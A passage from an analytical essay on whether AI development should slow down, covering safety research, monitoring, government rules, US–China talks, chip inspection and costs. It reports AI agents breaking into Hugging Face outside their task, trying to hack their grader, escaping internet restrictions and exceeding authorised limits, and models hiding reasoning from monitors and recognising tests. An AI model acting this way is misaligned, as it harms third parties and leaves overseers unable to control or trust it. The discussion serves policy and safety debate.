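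Workers might also settle for less than a ban. If AI companies offered displaced staff generous pay-offs, many could reasonably accept, and the coalition would lose its largest group of supporters. A labour movement that did win a ban might extend it to alignment research, fearing that this leads to the systems that replace people. Sterri and Skjelbred hope that unions would distinguish alignment research from work on capabilities, in which case safety research could continue while capabilities stopped advancing.

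A coalition can reduce these risks by writing separate conditions into the law. The data-centre bill that Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced partly does this, but its safety condition concerns approval before release, so it does not cover what a company does with a model it has not released. Campaigners who mainly fear loss of control would need to insist on rules for training and internal use that would stay in force even if every displaced worker were fully compensated.

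## Does safety research need AI to slow down?

Safety research probably does need AI to slow down, because companies are making their models more capable faster than they are learning to control them. The evidence for this became much stronger during 2026. It is less clear that companies would use the extra time well. The delays they have accepted so far are also much shorter than the year or two that Dario Amodei thinks would make a large difference.

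### The argument

The argument is that AI's abilities are growing faster than alignment and monitoring (checking what a model is doing and why), and that loss of control and serious misuse become more likely as this gap widens. A slowdown would give safety researchers more time before the most dangerous models arrive, and they would use it to close the gap.

Senior people at two rival companies made this argument within a week of each other in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer, mainly because it now helps build the next generation of AI. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm that is more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet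 and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He believes an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), puts more weight on how little anyone understands these systems. Developers grow a model more than they design it, and their large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise them. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer", and he hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards.

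Neither Amodei nor Pachocki gives protecting jobs as a reason to slow down. Amodei names serious economic disruption as one of AI's risks, but not as a reason for slowing down. Pachocki worries that a few people with a large computer will be able to do what used to take thousands of experts. His concern is who would hold power, and he doesn't discuss how those experts would earn a living.

Their argument could lead AI to take over some scientists' work sooner. Pachocki wants OpenAI to build an automated AI researcher and use it on the alignment problem, so alignment researchers might be among the first scientists affected. He also writes that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematical research but gives this low priority because automated alignment research is more urgent. That low priority did little to protect mathematicians, since OpenAI took on the Navier–Stokes problem in the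 same month.

### Agents that broke their limits

The attack that alarmed Amodei took place in July, during a test of hacking skills. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose site developers use to share AI models, although this was not part of their task. They also tried to hack the system that was grading them. OpenAI says that the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and that it did not work out until 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

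According to Pachocki, the agents did not try to manipulate people into helping them. OpenAI's training had apparently worked for the rule against manipulation but failed for others, which suggests that companies can't yet predict which of its trained rules a model will follow in an unfamiliar situation.

OpenAI then slowed some of its own work. It paused one kind of training for two weeks in August. In September it paused more training after an agent in a training run got round the restrictions on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported. Reuters reported later that month that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

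Amodei says that Anthropic, by contrast, delayed because it wanted to hold itself to a higher standard, and that no safety or security incident prompted the delay (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*). The company has also paused the general release of new frontier models and held back full internal use of one.

This is good evidence that companies sometimes fail to contain their present agents and may be slow to notice, but we cannot calculate the probability of extinction from it. Nobody outside the companies knows how many agents ran without incident, so we cannot calculate how often containment fails either. A system that breaks into a website is also far less capable than one that could defeat every attempt to stop it. Amodei's forecast about the internet and published estimates of the chance of extinction are informed guesses.

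The safety argument doesn't depend on a precise probability, though. If companies can't keep today's agents within limits and expect much more capable ones soon, they have a reason to find out why today's agents exceed those limits before building the new ones.

### Why good behaviour is hard to check

Companies mainly teach a model good behaviour in two ways, and Pachocki describes a weakness in each. They can reward the model for following written principles while it works on tasks, which is usually effective but can fail in situations the training did not cover. They can also train it on texts that encourage good conduct. But if they then train it hard enough to achieve difficult goals, it may learn to bend its reasoning to justify whatever achieves them.

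People's ability to see a model's reasoning matters a great deal. Models like Astra write out their thoughts before they answer. In training, OpenAI rewards the result but tries not to reward or punish the thoughts, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention. Staff and other AI systems can then read the thoughts for warning signs.

Pachocki says OpenAI can rely on this method less and less. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and the company has to supervise many of those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they solve more problems without writing anything down. He thinks better methods may be possible, but expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

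This supports the first step of the argument, though alignment has also improved. Pachocki says Astra is significantly better aligned than the model before it, and there is no common scale for comparing progress in alignment with progress in capability. However, he gives a reason to expect the gap to persist: current training methods improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to measure. A computer can check whether a program runs, but it is much harder to check whether a model would behave well if it thought nobody was watching, especially since Astra can often tell that it is being tested.

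### AI that helps to build AI

Recursive self-improvement means AI designing and building its own successor. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, no system can yet do this without people, and it may never happen, but it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

An invented example shows its danger for safety research. Suppose a company takes six months to build a new model, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. The next model takes four months, the one after that less than three, and the fourth less than two. If people need two months to examine each model, they keep up for three generations and then fall behind. Amodei's waiting period is meant to solve this problem. With a three-month wait, each generation takes at least three months, however good the models become.

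AI already does a lot of the work. OpenAI's researchers get 3.1 days of machine work for every day they work themselves, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Anthropic's Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, and the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down*.

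According to Reporter.gr's *Ο Claude «ηγείται» πλέον στο 26% των εργασιών έρευνας και ανάπτυξης*, Claude could lead about 26% of Anthropic's research and development work by September, up from close to zero in February. People still gave general directions and supervised. Anthropic used a version of Claude to make these ratings, which people then checked.

These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much faster models improve. Eight times as much code does not necessarily mean eight times as much progress, since some of that code may matter little. In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from automated research, partly because Anthropic relied on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence.

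In the spring it was still reasonable to doubt that AI was speeding up its own development much. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* discussed other explanations for Anthropic's faster progress. The company might have been catching up with rivals, or made an unusually large increase in computing power that it could not repeat. Even in the autumn, someone looking only at released models could argue that a single model had jumped ahead and that no lasting doubling of the pace had appeared.

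In a report of 5 November, METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic had given METR's researchers about 11 weeks of access to internal data, including test results for unreleased models. The researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speedup.

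METR thinks AI accounts for roughly 80% of the acceleration but considers this number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Its wider range for the overall speed-up is 1.3 to 3 times. The test scores cover tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* mentions that METR's staff disagreed on some points.

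Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish says that the details are commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. That is a fair reason, but it leaves the public dependent on METR's judgement. A doubling at Anthropic now seems more likely than not to be roughly right, but it would be a mistake to assume the same everywhere, because the report covers only one company.

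### Could companies just do more safety research?

Faster progress widens the gap only if safety research does not speed up as well. Suppose that dangerous models are a distance *D* away, that capabilities advance by *c* a year, and that safety researchers do *w* units of useful work a year. Before dangerous models arrive, they will have done

*wD*/*c*

units of work. If *c* doubles and *w* stays the same, they get half as much done. If AI doubles both, nothing changes.

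AI probably helps with some safety work, such as finding security holes, about as much as with building models, since researchers can test whether a hole is real. It probably helps less with judging whether a model has good intentions, because nobody has a reliable way to score the answer. Some safety work also takes a fixed amount of calendar time, such as watching how a model behaves over months of use or waiting for outsiders to repeat an experiment.

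The formula suggests that raising *w* is an alternative to slowing down. Reporter.gr also reports that Anthropic recently put about 6% of its research computing power into safety. Doubling that to 12% would leave 88% for everything else instead of 94%, so other research would lose about a sixteenth of its computing power. If computing power were all that mattered, this would double the amount of safety work and slow development very little. To achieve as much by slowing down alone, the company would have to halve its pace.

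The most serious objection to slowing AI down for the sake of safety research is that companies could instead give safety researchers more computing power, which is a targeted remedy and looks very cheap. But twice the computing power will not produce twice the progress if researchers are short of good ideas, experienced people or time. Companies should surely spend more on safety anyway. The case for a slowdown then depends on how much safety research more spending cannot speed up, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

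### Do researchers need stronger models first?

Some people think a slowdown would hold back safety research, because researchers learn most from advanced models. History gives this view some support. Pachocki points out that progress in alignment and monitoring has usually come together with general progress in AI. For example, researchers could monitor a model's written reasoning only after models began to reason in writing.

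Amodei used to find this argument convincing, and he still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. To him, trying to solve the alignment problem with the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Those models could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of much deception, so there was little to study. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight.

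If he is right about current models, the objection is much weaker for now. Researchers already have many failures to explain, including the Hugging Face attack, and they have unreleased models to study. Anthropic finished three of these between July and October, according to The Indian Express, and its safety staff could study them for some time without anyone training a fourth.

The objection still counts against a very long pause, since some problems may appear only in stronger models. It applies less to a slowdown than to a complete stop, because stronger models still arrive, with more time between them. Anyone who thinks the next model will always be worth more to safety research than another year with the present one should also say when this would stop being true. Otherwise the same reasoning would support building a model that nobody could control, since researchers could learn a lot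 from it.

Pachocki considers defence the strongest reason for training much smarter models quickly. Powerful AI could secure infrastructure and stop rogue agents in real time. If criminals or careless companies are going to have such systems, everyone else may need something at least as good.

This is a real drawback of slowing down, but a defensive model has to be aligned too. If a company can't keep an agent within its limits, using a stronger one to guard a power grid creates a new danger. Companies can also do a lot with what they have. Anthropic found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems during its delay, before it began pretraining its next model. Pachocki himself thinks there is a narrow window in which to secure critical systems with the best current models, and warns against using the need for defence as an excuse for recklessness. How much the defensive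 argument matters depends largely on whether rivals abroad also slow down.

### Computing power that builds up in a pause

One objection to the simple pause was that it could be worse than none because of the compute overhang, the jump that companies could make when training resumed. Suppose companies normally quadruple the computing power used for their largest training run each year. If they stop training for two years while chip production continues, they can resume with a run 16 times as large as their last one. They would soon be roughly where they would have been without the pause, but would have missed any warning signs in the models in between.

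The effect would be smaller in practice if companies bought fewer chips during the pause because they had less use for them. But relying on this is risky, since a company that expected the pause to end might well keep buying. The effect would also be smaller because companies would lack the lessons that come from building the intermediate models.

A better answer is to limit how quickly companies may catch up. For example, a regulator could let each new training run use at most twice the computing power of the last and require three months of testing after each. A 16-fold jump takes four doublings, so this would spread it over at least a year. A limit on chip production, like the "hardwired" pause, would stop the computing power from accumulating.

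Research can accumulate during a delay, just as chips can. Anthropic's researchers kept looking for better methods during the company's six-week delay, so by Lifland's estimate the delay hardly slowed AI, though it may have improved the company's security.

Amodei's waiting period is less vulnerable to this problem, because companies would keep training models in steps and could use each new one for safety research during the wait. However, Lifland expects it to gain only about two months, whereas Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Anthropic has adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days.

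### Would companies use the time?

In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says he would use the extra time from a slowdown for operational excellence, alignment, testing, and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model). Operational excellence largely means not making avoidable mistakes, and a company can probably improve that in weeks. The other three are open research problems, and a few extra months may or may not be enough to make progress on them.

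Companies have strong commercial reasons to use the time for other work, such as preparing the next training run or improving existing products. Joe Benton, a safety researcher who left Anthropic shortly before Amodei's first essay, said that AI companies were "underinvesting in safety" (Singh, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*). In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. The AI researcher Gary Marcus had been harsher in June, when Anthropic called for the world to have the option of slowing AI. According to Outlook Business, he said the company did not plan to use the option and called its proposal "cost-free" rhetoric.

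That charge is harder to defend after November, because delaying a model and holding back releases must cost Anthropic some revenue. During the delay, the company also moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed those 18,000 issues, though that count does not measure how serious they were. Fixing security problems like these makes a model harder to steal or lose track of, but it does not make the model better aligned, and Anthropic has not yet shown that it used the weeks to improve its next model's alignment.

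METR found that Anthropic's progress had doubled, which shows that the company was speeding up during the weeks when Amodei was asking the industry to slow down. The finding is not evidence that the delay failed, because METR's access ended in October and the delay began in November.

It is also unclear how Anthropic would know it had done enough. Amodei believes it is possible to build AI safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or why he would find out in time if he were wrong. This objection seems right, because a company that has announced no test for success can always decide that it has succeeded.

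The remedy is to decide in advance how to use the delay. Before it starts, a company could publish the experiments it plans to run and the results that would make it extend the delay. Outsiders could then check whether it followed the plan. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi thinks the access they have given falls short, partly because the companies want to protect their secrets. METR's November report had the same weakness, although it came from a separate project.

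The risk of wasted time is therefore a good reason to attach conditions to a slowdown. It is a weaker reason to continue at full speed, which would give safety researchers less time and would not improve the companies' incentives.

### Now or at human level?

People who accept this argument disagree about when to slow down. Supporters of a surgical pause would wait, perhaps until AI is about as good as people at research, and alignment researchers can use thousands of copies as assistants. Others want to slow down now because they doubt anyone will manage to stop at the right moment.

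A rough calculation helps to show what the disagreement is about. Suppose that the available pause is equally long in either case. Let *q* be the value of a month of safety research at human level, compared with a month now, and let *p* be the chance that companies or governments really do pause when the time comes. Waiting is better only if

*pq* > 1.

If a later month is worth three times as much, waiting pays only if the chance of a timely pause is above one third.

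Supporters of waiting have a good case that *q* is high, since AI systems that can do research would be very useful assistants. But people would have to trust the assistants' work, and Pachocki's account of monitoring suggests that trusting it is becoming harder. If human-level systems could hide their reasoning, their help with alignment might be of little use or harmful.

The larger problem is *p*, because there may be no clear moment when AI reaches human level. Pachocki writes that AI can become very dangerous by surpassing enough human abilities, even if it doesn't surpass all of them, and that it is getting harder to tell how capable a model is. Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read METR's report and thought Anthropic appeared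 to have crossed that threshold already. McCandlish said that Anthropic would publish its own view in the coming weeks. A threshold will not work well as a signal to stop if experts can't tell whether a company has passed it.

By then, companies may also be unable to stop even if they want to. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives who increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own. Pressure from competitors is likely to grow as the models become more valuable.

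However, an early pause may use up a company's lead over its rivals, or the public's patience, before either is most needed. This is a reasonable worry about a complete stop, but it applies less to the milder measures that Katja Grace counts as slowing AI, such as halting particular kinds of work. A company could now forbid its models from running AI research unsupervised and still save a general pause for later.

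The world can also prepare for a pause without starting one now. In June, Anthropic's staff argued for having the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development so that alignment research and society could keep up, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic warns ‘self-improving AI’ could arrive sooner than expected*. Building a way to verify a pause would raise *p* without anyone losing their lead.

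The two sides may not have long to settle the question. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it has little confidence in that conclusion. According to thezvi, a naive extrapolation puts AI that builds its own successors less than a year away. Such extrapolations are often wrong, but if this one is roughly right, a pause at human level would have to start at most about a year later than an immediate pause, and work on making it enforceable would have to start almost at once.

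## Do governments and institutions need AI to slow down?

Governments probably need AI to slow down, because companies can train several new models in the time it takes to pass one law. This would be true even if safety researchers solved alignment and every model did exactly what its developer intended. Such a model could still produce more work than auditors can check, or give one person power that used to require an army.

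But extra time helps only if governments use it. By early December 2026, the US government had voluntary promises from six companies and had begun talks with China, but neither step limits how fast anyone develops AI.

### Rules, consent and concentrated power

The most practical argument here is that governments need time to write rules and train inspectors. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a day to say hello. Suppose a law takes two years to pass and come into force. If companies finish a new generation of models every six months, the law arrives four generations late. That delay grows to twelve generations if AI speeds up its own development and each generation takes two months.

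Legislators can reduce this problem by writing rules that don't depend on a particular model, such as a duty to report serious incidents. Hiring and training inspectors is harder, and inspectors who understood last year's systems may not understand this year's.

A second version of the argument is about public consent. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would give it more time to deliberate. Elections are too infrequent to provide that say if AI keeps its present pace. Americans next elect a Congress in November 2028, whereas the naive extrapolation from METR's report puts AI that builds its own successors less than a year away. A poll by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, found that 64% agreed with its Statement on Superintelligence and 5% supported the status quo, but such a poll is a poor substitute for a vote.

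The third version is about concentration of power. A ruler who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and they sometimes refuse. AI that reliably obeyed its owner would remove this check, so better alignment could make the problem worse. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei's June essay presents the state as both a legitimate protector and a possible instrument of tyranny. The danger differs from gradual disempowerment because a few people would gain the power that everyone else lost.

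Each version suggests conditions for returning to full speed:

| Purpose of the slowdown | What should be in place first | How people could tell |
|---|---|---|
| Rules and inspection | A legal duty to test models and report incidents, and trained inspectors who can stop a training run | Inspectors find violations that someone has planted to test them |
| Public consent | Published facts about what companies are building, and a vote by an elected legislature | The vote is public, though it is harder to tell whether voters understood the choice |
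| Preventing concentrated power | Limits on what one company or official can order AI to do, which courts can enforce against the government too | Difficult, because such limits may fail only when somebody powerful breaks them |

The first condition is the clearest, and parts of it already exist. California and New York require frontier developers to publish test results and safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of proposals with the same title as Amodei's essay, would add regular risk reports and at least one qualified independent evaluator for each company.

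A slowdown meant to protect scientists' jobs has no comparable end point. AI that can do a scientist's work today will still be able to do it in ten years, so the slowdown would have to continue for as long as anyone wanted scientists to have those jobs. A slowdown to protect only today's scientists would have to last until they retired, whereas a government could meet the condition for inspection in a few years if it tried.

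### "Pacing the Frontier"

The best-known request of this kind is "Pacing the Frontier", a 28 July 2026 letter from employees of the AI companies. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks, develop security measures and strengthen oversight. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

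thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, counted 1,224 signatories on the day after publication, and Willison gives 1,324 in early August. They include Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. By one early count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, against 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and its AI company DeepMind. Those percentages are rough, because the staff numbers came from LinkedIn. They also say little about the employees who didn't sign, who may have disagreed or never seen the letter.

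The employees said they needed a government because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman had discussed the need for pacing with White House officials, and that he said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording. So the letter was partly a company's message as well as its employees', which matters when judging who would benefit.

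Jason Wolfe, a signatory at OpenAI, wants to start with more openness about training and internal use. He argues that the public and policymakers can't make democratic decisions without the necessary information. Greater openness would not require a slowdown, and governments could demand it now.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that AI could cause human extinction, thought the letter too soft. He asked how oversight would solve the problem if AI systems could improve themselves beyond human control. Good government can't replace alignment, because an inspector can order a company to stop before it builds an uncontrollable system but can do little about one that already exists.

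### What happened to Amodei's three proposals

In his September essay, Amodei turned the employees' general request into three proposals. He wrote that companies could pace development without halting training. They would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders would confirm that they had done so.

Under the proposal for **embedded evaluators**, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed to this at once, and Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that OpenAI followed. Companies have come closer to adopting this proposal than any other.

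One proposal is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. This is legally risky in the United States. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. The companies have since agreed to common safeguards, but not to a speed limit.

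Under global coordination, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify compliance. The New Indian Express's *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of agreement with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. Talks with China are under way but have not produced an agreement to slow down.

President Trump rejected the general idea within days. According to The New Indian Express, he called fear of AI a "hoax" and said "whoever wins AI wins". His administration preferred to let companies supervise themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

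The result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the one-page document on 29 September. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control. Companies monitor their models during training and use, internal teams check the monitoring, outside auditors check it again, and an independent committee of the board reviews the audits and makes sure the company fixes any faults.

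This partly overlaps with Amodei's first proposal, but the accord is voluntary, and the companies choose and pay their own auditors. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose serious penalties. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

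Progress since then has been slow. On 3 December, officials met the companies to set dates, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees meet by 31 January. Agreeing on this timetable took 65 days, about as long as the shortest version of Amodei's proposed waiting period.

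In October, the administration also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. The force has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Even a 90-day wait would end before the government had finished that report, let alone passed a law based on it.

### Talks between the United States and China

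China's commerce ministry said the US and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. At a summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to continue the dialogue, with another round by November, and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry confirmed both agreements.

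US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the next steps in a speech in November. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that he expects the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. That could be valuable because two governments that use the same tests would find it easier to agree on which models are dangerous.

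The incident channel needs a lot of preparation. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology policy specialist Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other. An AI agent that breaks into foreign websites might qualify. OpenAI took a week to work out that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, so even an honest government might warn the other too late.

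Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. This may reduce the risk of an accidental war, but it does little about concentrated power, because the person involved could be a dictator. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough.

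Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the rule, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told VOA that the limited results of the September summit may be about as much as the current relationship allows. China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up.

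Chinese critics see the call for a slowdown as part of this rivalry. Alberto quotes a Global Times article that describes Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's development and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". The complaint has some basis. Amodei says the United States should not lose its lead through pacing, and The New Indian Express notes that he also wants tighter chip controls, so a Chinese official could reasonably doubt his offer to slow down together.

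### Slowing alone and slowing together

When one company delays a model, its rivals can keep working, outsiders may be unable to check what it has stopped, and it can start again at any time. A verified agreement also changes what the rivals do. *Coordinated Pausing*, an earlier proposal for AI developers, describes arrangements, ranging from voluntary to legally required, in which several companies pause related work when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. They resume only after meeting safety thresholds.

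An invented example shows why checking matters. Suppose two countries each value the result at 10 if both slow down and at 4 if both race. If only one races, it values the result at 12 and the other at 0. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 4, though both would prefer 10.

Now suppose inspectors have a probability *d* of catching a country that cheats, early enough for the other to start racing again and bring both back to 4. Cheating is then worth

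12(1 − *d*) + 4*d* = 12 − 8*d*.

Keeping the agreement is worth 10, so it is the better choice if *d* is above one quarter. Inspection can therefore work even if it is far from perfect.

The answer depends heavily on how much each side expects to gain by winning. If racing alone is worth 40 instead of 12, inspectors have to catch more than five in six cheats. Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins, and Bessent has said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". Both remarks imply a very large gain from winning. If leaders believe this, an agreement needs far better inspection.

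The New Indian Express describes a more detailed model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. It also includes the gap between the two sides, the harm from losing control, and uncertainty about whether the prize exists. In one of its four outcomes, the leader pauses while the country behind races to catch up. The researchers find that this outcome ends when the country behind comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, rather than when it gets fewer chips. A two-player model can't predict what China would do, but it suggests that sharing evidence about incidents with Beijing could achieve more than Amodei's essay implies by giving the idea so little space.

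Rivals may still refuse, and a slowdown by the United States alone could last only as long as its lead over them. This is a good reason to build the means of inspection first, as the employees asked.

### Inspecting chips and data centres

Inspectors would start with chips, because training a frontier model takes many of them and few factories can make the most advanced ones. Governments could register each chip when it leaves the factory and require owners to report where it goes. Large data centres are also hard to hide, because one with 100,000 advanced chips uses well over 100 megawatts of electricity and needs cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images.

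The New Indian Express points out that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes. To tell what a centre is doing, inspectors would need access to records of its work that the company could not secretly change. A centre with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours to account for in a 30-day month. If its records show 60 million chip-hours of serving customers, inspectors can ask about the other 12 million. They could also rerun a few recorded jobs, chosen at random, to see whether the results match.

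They would also have to know who is renting the chips. The new American rule on remote access exists because a company can use chips in another country.

This kind of inspection works best for large training runs. It would be much worse at limiting how fast AI improves itself, because better methods can come from ideas and many small experiments that satellites can't detect. The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries couldn't reliably detect them. An early agreement on AI would probably have to make a similar compromise by limiting chips and large training runs but not research methods, so it would slow AI less than it appeared to.

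Governments can prepare much of this without slowing AI development. IFP, the think tank where Fist and Khan work, wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. It also recommends that countries with national AI institutes develop the technical skills together.

### Would the rules protect the leading companies?

Critics on the left and right suspect that AI companies want a slowdown for commercial reasons. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that only established companies could afford to comply with the rules, which would stifle new competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that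 work as a "moat" against competitors.

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually obtain their own regulation, which operates mainly for their benefit. In response to Amodei's essay, Trump asked when business leaders had ever requested rules that would bankrupt them. Stigler's work suggests that they may request rules that hurt their competitors more. A compliance cost of $50 million a year would be 0.1% of a company's $50 billion revenue, but half of a competitor's $100 million.

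A government can limit this damage by applying the rules only to companies that train frontier models. That would spare most small companies, though not one trying to catch up with the leaders. The government can also set the limits itself, so that competitors don't have to negotiate them in private or get an exemption to do so. Amodei calls regulation of all American frontier companies the most effective method of pacing.

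The form of the limit also matters. Suppose the leading company trains with 100 units of computing power and a rival with 25. If the law lets each double its computing power once a year, the leader will always have four times as much. If the law instead caps everyone at 100 units, the rival can catch up in two years. A leader that wanted only safety should be willing to accept the cap. Amodei writes that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", so it would be worth asking him which limit he would support.

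A commercial motive doesn't make the argument for a slowdown wrong. Karpf would not trust Amodei to set the pace, but he agrees with him that competition for profit can make AI's risks worse. Karpf concludes that somebody outside the industry should set the pace.

### Who would control the slowdown?

Giving that decision to a government creates another danger. An agency that could inspect every large data centre and stop any training run would have enormous power over an industry that much of the economy depends on. A president could use it to punish a company that supported the opposition. Worse, a government could stop private companies while secretly continuing its own military project. It would then have the only frontier model in the country, which is the kind of concentrated power the slowdown was meant to prevent.

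Dividing the work would help. One body could inspect, another could order a halt, and a court could hear appeals within days. The rules would have to cover government projects, with inspectors who do not answer to the people running them. An international agreement would add some protection, since China and the United States would each want to inspect the other's military data centres. Those inspections would also make the agreement hard for both governments to accept.

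These safeguards depend on institutions that already work reasonably well. In a country where the president can ignore the courts, a licensing agency might do more harm than good, and publishing information about AI companies would be a safer first step.

Governments may also waste the time a slowdown gives them. The American record since September gives little reason for confidence, and an open-ended slowdown would let officials postpone hard decisions. It would be better to write conditions and dates into the law. For example, Congress could give an agency 18 months to train inspectors and show in a test that they can find planted violations. If the agency failed, the law could require a public vote in Congress on whether to extend the slowdown, so that it could not continue merely because nobody had done the work.

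## What would a slowdown cost?

The main harm from slowing AI is that some people would die waiting for treatments AI could have helped find. If AI would eventually prevent half of all deaths, each year of delay would mean about 31 million more deaths, roughly 0.4% of everyone alive. A one-year delay that lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points would still save lives on balance. A delay that made AI no safer would be very hard to justify, and protecting scientists' jobs would not justify it unless AI did almost nothing for medicine.

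### What people would wait for

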